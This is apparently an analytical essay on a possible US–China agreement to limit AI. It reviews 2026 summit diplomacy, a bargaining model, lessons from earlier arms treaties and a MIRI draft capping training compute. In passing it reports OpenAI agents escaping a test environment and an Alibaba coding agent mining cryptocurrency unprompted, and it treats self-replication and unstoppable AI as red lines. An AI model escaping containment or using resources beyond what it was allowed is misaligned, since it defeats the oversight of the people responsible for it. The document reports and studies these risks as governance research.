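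Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump rejected global regulation of AI that day, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails", though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) from the news aggregator BigGo Finance.

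The Chinese account does not confirm this. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the readout from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. According to the readout, Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", a term Xi does not use, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The readout does not mention guardrails. Since the phrase comes from one interview and is undefined, it is at most evidence that Trump no longer objects to the word.

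Bessent reported a more specific result in a television interview the next day, saying that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the scope of the promise in three different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets in an attack ordered by a general would satisfy the last version but not the first.

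Xinhua's readout leaves out the military agreement too. Xi's call for human control is broad enough to include it, and China may have chosen not to publicise it. But until a Chinese official repeats the promise or the two sides publish a text, the agreement is an American claim about what China accepted. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is firmer evidence because both governments issued it.

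It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. It was still due on 17 November, and neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions that it had happened. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which ends on 10 January 2027. The G20 is unlikely to produce an agreement on AI limits, since the United States has asked its members to keep the group out of AI governance. The two presidents could still add to their own arrangements there.

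### Chip controls, Chinese rules and company appeals

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips again. The new rules also restrict chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the best chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. He presented the new controls as firm policy and named no Chinese concession that would loosen them, though they might have been meant as something to trade away. For now, a Chinese negotiator should assume that the United States would not accept an agreement that gives China access to the best chips.

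Offering China access to chips may also win fewer concessions than it used to. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Chinese officials have often demanded looser export controls before talking about AI, but that a government adviser now thinks they may drop the condition because Chinese models have improved. The September dialogue went ahead without any such easing. Bessent also said that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s while China built up its own chip industry. China may still be short of chips despite the low orders. The same article cites an estimate that it has only a seventh of America's computing power, so its government may be accepting a shortage now to become independent later.

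China's domestic rules show that its government is willing to control AI companies, although mostly for other reasons. Since August 2023, generative AI services that can influence public opinion have needed a security assessment before opening to the public. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, and limits on training would have to cover those models. In March 2026, the government warned that a popular AI agent could leak data and banned state employees from using it.

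Some Chinese officials now also talk about losing control of AI. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement. An internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped a test environment. These are only statements so far. But China's government already approves AI services one by one, so it would find it easier to add a rule on training than would an American administration that opposes strong regulation in principle.

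The heads of two American AI companies have also made appeals. On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI, and said a one-page document would be enough. The same day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. Trump rejected the idea, saying the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media dismissed it as a ploy to hold China back. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had also urged the United States to stop selling chip-making equipment to China.

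For a Chinese negotiator, these appeals are poor evidence of what Trump would accept, since he refused them. They are better evidence about the second level of the game. Companies that want a deal could reduce opposition in Congress, and their public support would make it harder for critics to argue that limits would ruin the industry. But a company may support limits because they would hurt its rivals more, so its position on a particular text matters more than its position on slowing down in general.

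### How far ahead the United States is

The size of the American lead depends on what is being compared. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that the best American models were six months ahead, but Chinese companies have released several strong models since April 2026, so the gap may have narrowed. The estimate of one-seventh for computing power implies a much larger lead. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chip manufacturing, although he has an interest in defending the controls.

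In the two-state model, a smaller lead for A shifts the range of shares for A that both states would accept, but doesn't narrow it as long as they agree on the odds. Suppose A's chance of coming out ahead falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and B's rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The range then moves from 0.45–0.95 to 0.30–0.80. But if only B revises its estimate, A still insists on at least 0.45 while B accepts no more than 0.80, so the width of the range falls from 0.50 to 0.35. New Chinese models could therefore make a deal harder if American officials attribute them to copying and Chinese officials see them as proof of equal skill.

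The kind of lead also affects which limits each side would prefer. If the United States has seven units of computing power for every one in China, a freeze at current levels would preserve that ratio. A common ceiling of four units would force the United States to leave three idle, while China could quadruple its own. The United States should therefore prefer a freeze and China a common ceiling, even if they fear the technology equally. Limits on the most capable models would divide them differently, because China is closer to the United States in model capability than in computing power.

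### Terms within reach and the problem of distrust

The record supports a rough estimate for each kind of term:

| Term | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2024 |
| Regular dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent expects it | Plausible, since Xi supports dialogue on risks |
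| Humans involved in major military operations | Agreed, according to Bessent | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Looser chip controls | Unlikely after the controls of 16 November | Wanted, but perhaps less than before |
| Limits on training, with inspections | Unlikely while Trump opposes strong regulation | Unclear, since Xi has urged human control without proposing limits |

Both governments appear willing to accept terms that require little of them. Pessimists argue that distrust will keep them from agreeing to more. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese AI companies of systematically extracting data from American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China's commerce ministry called such methods standard practice and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished the companies. Two days later, Anthropic alleged that users from China's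 armed forces had entered weapons plans into its models. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyberweapons.

In the two-state model, this kind of distrust raises both the chance that cheating goes undetected and the loss from letting inspectors in. If the chance rose from 10 to 25 percent and the loss from 5 to 15, the gain from restraint in the base case would fall to zero and the zone would shrink to a single point. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said before the Washington summit that he was not optimistic about anything beyond a statement of principles, and that going further might require an accident or a crisis.

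The opposing view is that rivals can make agreements without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis and later allowed each other's inspectors into their missile sites. Loss of control of AI would also threaten both countries, and China has already had scares. The Chinese technology company Alibaba disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions. After the Beijing summit, researchers at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), despite its title, advised readers not to rule the two presidents out.

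The September summit went somewhat further than Jiang had expected. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that it brought no major breakthrough but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The summit shows that the two countries can reach some agreement on AI despite their distrust. It is weak evidence about whether they would accept a serious one, because neither the dialogue nor the channel requires inspections, and either side can stop taking part and lose almost nothing.

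The incident channel could provide better evidence. A government that used the channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own AI would be giving a rival useful information and trusting that rival not to exploit it. A government with no interest in a deal would rarely do that, so the other side would learn more from a single honest report than from another joint statement about human control.

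## Learning from earlier treaties

The United States and China have made almost no commitments on AI that either could break, so their record can't show how well limits would hold up. Earlier weapons treaties offer some evidence, but people tend to cite whichever one suits their argument. Supporters of inspections cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, while sceptics cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. It is more useful to compare several cases and identify what made each agreement easy or hard to reach and keep.

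### Features to compare

Five features matter most, and four of them directly affect the terms of the two-state model. If outsiders can see the activity a treaty limits, the chance of undetected cheating, q, is low even without inspectors. Civilian uses raise q, because a state can pass off forbidden work as civilian work. They also raise the cost of inspections, c, because inspectors may learn commercial secrets. The gain from cheating determines H, the harm to the other side. Each additional party is another state that could cheat. Finally, if the technology changes quickly, limits that worked at signing may soon restrict the wrong thing.

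These features depend on what an agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare two ways to stop a state from building nuclear weapons. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, involves a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning existing material into bombs would require access to many military bases, where a state could pass off the work as tests of ordinary explosives. The level of the limit also matters, because a state gains much more from hiding one warhead if it is permitted none than if it is permitted a hundred. For AI, large training runs and algorithm research therefore need separate ratings.

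### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting the technology under an international authority. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the plan and the talks that followed.

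The order of the steps favoured the United States. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process and would hand them over last. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, its secrecy about its research and its secrecy about its uranium and thorium, and that the plan required it to give up both immediately. The United States could then have abandoned the plan, knowing more about its rival and having given up almost nothing. In the two-state model, a first stage like this improves one side's prospects without a deal and worsens the other's, so the side that gains can demand better terms for the remaining stages.

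Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months after the treaty took effect, each country would set its own penalties for violations, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before it had any reliable way to check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

The two sides were just as far apart on inspection. The American military wanted information about Soviet capabilities. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that inspectors would locate their atomic plants for a preventive attack, and that inspections would weaken the regime at home. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both sides. Baruch instead spent much of his effort on the veto, which hardly mattered because other states could have acted against a violator without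 the Security Council. He had stressed the veto so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise on it.

In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 it and the United States had more than 10,000 warheads between them.

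Historians and policy researchers disagree about whether a fairer plan could have succeeded. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would see an AI agreement the same way if it locked in one country's lead.

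Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed anyway. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and one war plan assumed it would probably continue until 1956. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that there is less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, but the evidence suggests that no deal would have been acceptable to both governments, whatever the order of the steps. A fair sequence is still worth designing, because an unfair one could ruin a deal that both sides wanted.

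An earlier American draft, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed that the international authority spread its reactors and other plants among several countries, so that no single state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. This idea may be useful for AI, because an agreement that moved AI chips into monitored data centres would raise the same question of where to put them.

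### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new fleets. In 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (FCDO, 1924). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties also agreed to stop building most new capital ships for ten years. The United States gave up 771,000 tons of existing and planned ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012).

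No inspectors checked compliance, since battleships were so hard to hide. The British Admiralty expected spies to miss small excesses in tonnage but to notice large ones. The treaty also banned preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches.

Competition then moved to ships that the treaty did not cap. A ship did not count as a capital ship if it was no more than 10,000 tons and its guns were no larger than 8 inches (treaty text, National Library of New Zealand copy), so navies could build as many cruisers at those limits as they liked. Arms Control Wonk calls the ten-year pause a fiction because rivalry shifted to heavy cruisers and submarines.

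The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set separate tonnage limits for aircraft carriers, which navies had hardly begun to use. According to an official U.S. Navy history, each country could also convert two existing capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The treaty limited battleships while encouraging navies to experiment with carriers, which had replaced battleships as the most important warships twenty years later.

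Later agreements extended the limits to smaller ships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presents the naval treaties as an example of mutual benefit. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* calls the conference only a truce in the contest for the Pacific. Coe and Vaynman take a middle position, crediting the treaties with reducing spending on large warships for more than a decade while other kinds of arming continued.

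A limit on training compute could similarly redirect effort. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects AI to keep improving under such a limit because developers would find better algorithms and data. That would be a more serious problem than the cruisers were, because a cruiser could not do a battleship's job, while a better algorithm can produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent.

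### The INF Treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases, and some lived beside a missile factory in the other country. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty Americans spent thirteen years at a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, checking that no truck left with a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

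US negotiators of the INF Treaty knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they accepted that risk to protect their own secrets. The treaty's complete ban also made violations easier to recognize, because any sighting of a banned missile after the deadline would have proved a breach. If a treaty permits some missiles, an inspector who sees one has to work out whether it is over the limit.

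The factory sensor described earlier suggests that clever inspection methods made the treaty possible, though politics was also changing. Vaynman explains why political upheaval can help negotiators. A state that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign. If upheaval makes the state less sure, a closely monitored agreement becomes worth the risk.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a treaty is worth 25 to a state if its rival is honest, costs it 100 if the rival cheats undetected, and is worth nothing if inspectors catch the rival in time. Inspectors catch four cheats out of five. If the state thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its rival would cheat, the treaty is worth

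0.1 × 25 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = −15.5

If it lowers that estimate to 50 percent, the treaty is worth

0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.5

Without good inspections, it would still refuse. If it could catch only one cheat in five, the treaty would be worth −27.5 even at the lower estimate.

Vaynman's evidence for the American side includes interviews with participants. In September 1987, three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet memos from late 1986 discuss Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders wondered whether Reagan had become serious about limits, but she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

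Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five years between accusation and withdrawal fit that argument, but they are not evidence against resident inspectors, who had already left. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the treaty with making competition between East and West more stable and predictable.

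### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors to check compliance. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, so the gain from cheating may have seemed small.

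The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. Russia and the United States still accuse each other of breaking the convention. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, none of the 189 parties has used the withdrawal clause, but the Soviet case shows that a state can remain a member while breaking the rules on an enormous scale.

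The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, checks that they do. Its roughly one hundred inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

Inspectors are worse at finding what states do not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but Baker and colleagues note that no state has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the general reluctance to politics, since states avoid accusing a violator backed by a great power.

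The chemical and biological weapons conventions differ in more than their inspections, so comparing them may not show that inspections work. An army needs tonnes of chemical weapons, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial. States also concluded the chemical convention after the Cold War, when the great powers trusted each other more. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological convention, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. If it was right, the biological convention lacks inspections because biology is hard to inspect, and an AI agreement that banned algorithm research would face the same difficulty.

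### Treaties that were never written

Many failed negotiations leave little record, whereas successful ones leave texts and archives. Governments that see no chance of agreement may never start talking. Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues use a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Neither collection is enough by itself to establish how often attempts fail.

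Testing whether countable weapons are easier to limit requires looking at weapons without treaties as well as those with them. Suppose treaties limit 20 kinds of weapons, 16 of them easy to count, and another 80 kinds have no treaty. If 64 of those 80 are easy to count, states have limited 20 percent of the countable weapons and 20 percent of the others, so being easy to count makes no difference. If only 16 of the 80 are easy to count, states have limited half of the countable weapons and about 6 percent of the others.

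Failed negotiations provide some of the missing evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles, but by 1972 they had agreed on similar limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. The Soviet Union had also begun to put its missiles in underground silos, which made them easier to tell apart from space rockets.

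A wider choice of cases can also correct a bias towards the Cold War. *AI and Arms Control*, from the American think tank CNAS, compares the successful ban on blinding lasers with failed attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. But hidden cheating can mislead researchers whichever cases they choose. Without the anthrax leak, defectors and Yeltsin's admission, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look like proof that a treaty can work without inspections.

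### Is AI too different?

Many critics reject these comparisons altogether. Hatz lists their reasons: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about the danger, and it changes fast and unpredictably. Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads bring it little extra security, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being strategically useful.

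Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point to practical differences. The chemical convention's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An inspectorate would also struggle to recruit and keep senior engineers from leading AI companies, who may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000.

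Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would probably fail for AI, or make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This answers the critics who object to any comparison, but it does not justify copying a treaty. Comparing feature by feature accounts for most of the listed differences, because each one becomes a poor rating for AI. This method is less reliable when AI combines several poor ratings that no earlier treaty had to address together.

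*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, while no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. A limit on training compute partly avoids this problem, since inspectors can count chips and monitor their use without judging whether a model is dangerous. Negotiators would still have to decide where to set the limit.

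In the table below, "yes" always marks a factor that favours agreement. The ratings for each case are rough judgements based on the history above and describe the situation when the parties negotiated.

| Case | Visible to outsiders? | Little civilian use? | Small gain from cheating? | Few parties? | Slow technological change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
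| Large warships, 1922 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | With inspectors | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | No | Disputed | No | Partly |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | With inspectors | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Large AI training runs | With inspectors | No | No | Partly | No |
| AI algorithm research | No | No | No | No | No |

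Large training runs most resemble atomic energy in 1946, when the talks failed. Algorithm research resembles biological weapons, but the gain from cheating could be much larger. Adding up the answers would be misleading, because in Coe and Vaynman's model inspections that expose no secrets can make up for a large gain from cheating. Negotiators can do little about AI's civilian uses or how fast it changes. They have more control over what inspectors can see and which secrets inspectors learn, and the missile negotiators of the 1980s reached agreement after changing those terms.

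## Choosing what to limit

The comparison with earlier treaties includes ratings of two AI activities, large training runs and algorithm research. Limits on these are the most demanding terms an agreement could contain, but states could begin with milder ones. The table lists six kinds of limit, from least to most demanding, and an agreement could combine several.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs | Could others recognise a breach? |
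|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Misreading another country's AI accident as an attack | Embarrassment and some secrets | Only if the incident comes out another way |
| Shared testing before release | Release of models that fail the tests | Delay, and access for the testers | Yes for an untested release, rarely for use inside a company |
| Prohibited uses | Particular harms, such as AI deciding on a nuclear launch | Giving up those uses | Often not, especially in military systems |
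| Prohibited capabilities ("red lines") | Models that can do specified dangerous things | Useful abilities that come with the dangerous ones | Only by testing a model that already exists |
| Caps on training compute | The largest training runs, whether dangerous or not | Better models, and part of the value of large data centres | Usually, if inspectors can find and monitor the chips |
| Restrictions on research | Better models from the same amount of compute | Scientific freedom and many useful discoveries | Rarely, unless an insider talks |

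### Notices, tests and prohibited uses

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September belongs at the top of the table. Advance notice of large training runs would require a little more from each country. Scher and colleagues include it in a possible path towards their full agreement, along with yearly confidential reports on each country's most important AI systems and data centres. An unannounced run would be easier to detect than a hidden accident, because a large run occupies a whole data centre for weeks, while an accident may leave no trace outside the company.

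Shared testing has some industry support. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that OpenAI proposed international safety standards on 21 September, the day after the New York talks. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue more broadly that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. But a testing rule that applies only at release would miss some of the most dangerous uses, because a company can use a model internally for months beforehand, including to help build the next one.

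An agreement can ban particular uses of AI without limiting the models themselves. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent people, gives several examples, including letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and AI that poses as a human. Such bans place little burden on developers, but governments resist them where the military value is high. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that states negotiating over autonomous weapons still disagree about which to ban and which only to restrict. A breach could also go undetected, since an army could remove the human from a decision by changing some software.

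### Red lines on what models can do

A ban on capabilities applies whatever the developer intends to do with the model. The campaign's examples include AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human permission, AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and AI that people cannot shut down after losing control of it. Autonomous replication or improvement is also the first red line listed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which leading scientists from China and Western countries agreed on in 2024.

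The campaign wanted governments to have a working agreement by the end of 2026, but they will miss that deadline. In late November the UN secretary-general asked countries to establish safeguards within another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, has become the main target for limits. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued jointly with the two organisations behind the red-lines campaign, urged governments to limit it. A few days later, Mark Brakel (2026) made the same demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, which responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models.

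The World Economic Forum (2025) suggests that a good red line should describe a well-defined, measurable behaviour that almost everyone finds unacceptable. Self-copying by a model onto outside computers without permission fits this description fairly well. Self-improvement fits less well because developers already use AI to write much of their code, so negotiators would have to decide how much human involvement separates ordinary programming from a breach.

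OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more general version. Developers would agree on common limits to capability and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, which would serve as the relaxation condition. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea but wants governments to adopt it worldwide, and asks how anyone would measure the limits and who would check them.

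Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes not even then. A new way of prompting an old model can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. A company could therefore cross a red line by accident, and inspectors would discover the breach only once the dangerous model existed.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would also have preferred to limit capability. They chose training compute as a substitute because a developer can estimate it before a run begins and inspectors can measure it. They compare their cap to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Their draft of November 2025 sorts training runs by size:

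| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

A developer planning a run in the monitored band would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the compute needed. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. An international technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety testing. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. A French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need the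 consent of both governments.

The cap was already low when Scher and colleagues wrote it, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The cap is now much further below the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run using the whole data centre would reach the cap in about eleven minutes.

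The rule on chips follows from the cap. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. (These times assume less precise arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast as the arithmetic in the earlier H100 example.) Within 120 days, each country would have to register every larger cluster and place it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members, and the United States and China could together limit how many the world produced.

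The research rules cover four subjects: much better or cheaper ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which only to monitor. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider these necessary, because better algorithms could otherwise make the cap ineffective.

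The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove that a project had this aim. A dispute over a breach would be about whether the training exceeded the limits.

### The case against a halt

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give up part of the American lead. Both countries could easily reach a cap of 10²⁴, so the United States' sevenfold advantage in computing power would no longer help it train better models. That advantage would still help it run existing models, and American companies could keep their best models private. China might therefore object that the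 halt preserved some of the lead, and Americans might object that it gave up the rest.

Whether these costs are acceptable depends heavily on the danger. In the base case of the two-state model, restraint gains the two states a combined 50, while the benefits from AI are worth 100. The zone of agreement would disappear if a halt destroyed more than half of those benefits. If racing carried a 3 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 5 percent, it would disappear if a halt destroyed more than a tenth of the benefits. At 10 percent, both states could prefer a halt even if it destroyed all the benefits. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10 percent risk, which they consider enough by itself to justify stopping. Someone who accepts their reasoning but puts the risk at 3 percent has good grounds for wanting narrower terms.

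Other critics doubt that a halt is achievable. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin argued in September that the industry's competing incentives could make even a slowdown unlikely. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing, but they expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger. Their technical arguments do little to support this political prediction.

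Some people who fear superintelligence think a shorter pause would be enough, because AI could soon do much of the research needed to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest problems, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they do not want to rely on it. Fearon's bargaining model suggests that a five-year agreement might still be easier to reach than a longer one.

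Another alternative is to let AI advance and build defences against its misuse, as societies have done with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues respond that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time. This is a good reason not to depend on defences alone, but it does not show that a halt is better than combining defences with testing and a higher cap.

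Monitoring chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse, because a successful superintelligence project could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This assumes someone could control a superintelligence, which they think is unlikely on the present course. But the added surveillance would begin as soon as the agreement took effect.

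### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap on compute limits capability less each year, because developers keep finding algorithms and data that achieve the same result with less computation. If they need *g* times less compute each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap *C* achieves what would take

C × gᵗ

today. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. More recent estimates are much higher:

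| Source of the factor | Compute saving each year | What 10²⁴ FLOP would match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' assumption | 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI, 80 percent range | 2× to 50× | 8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| MIRI, later estimate | 20× | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| MIRI, 80 percent range | 2× to 200× | 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10³⁰ |

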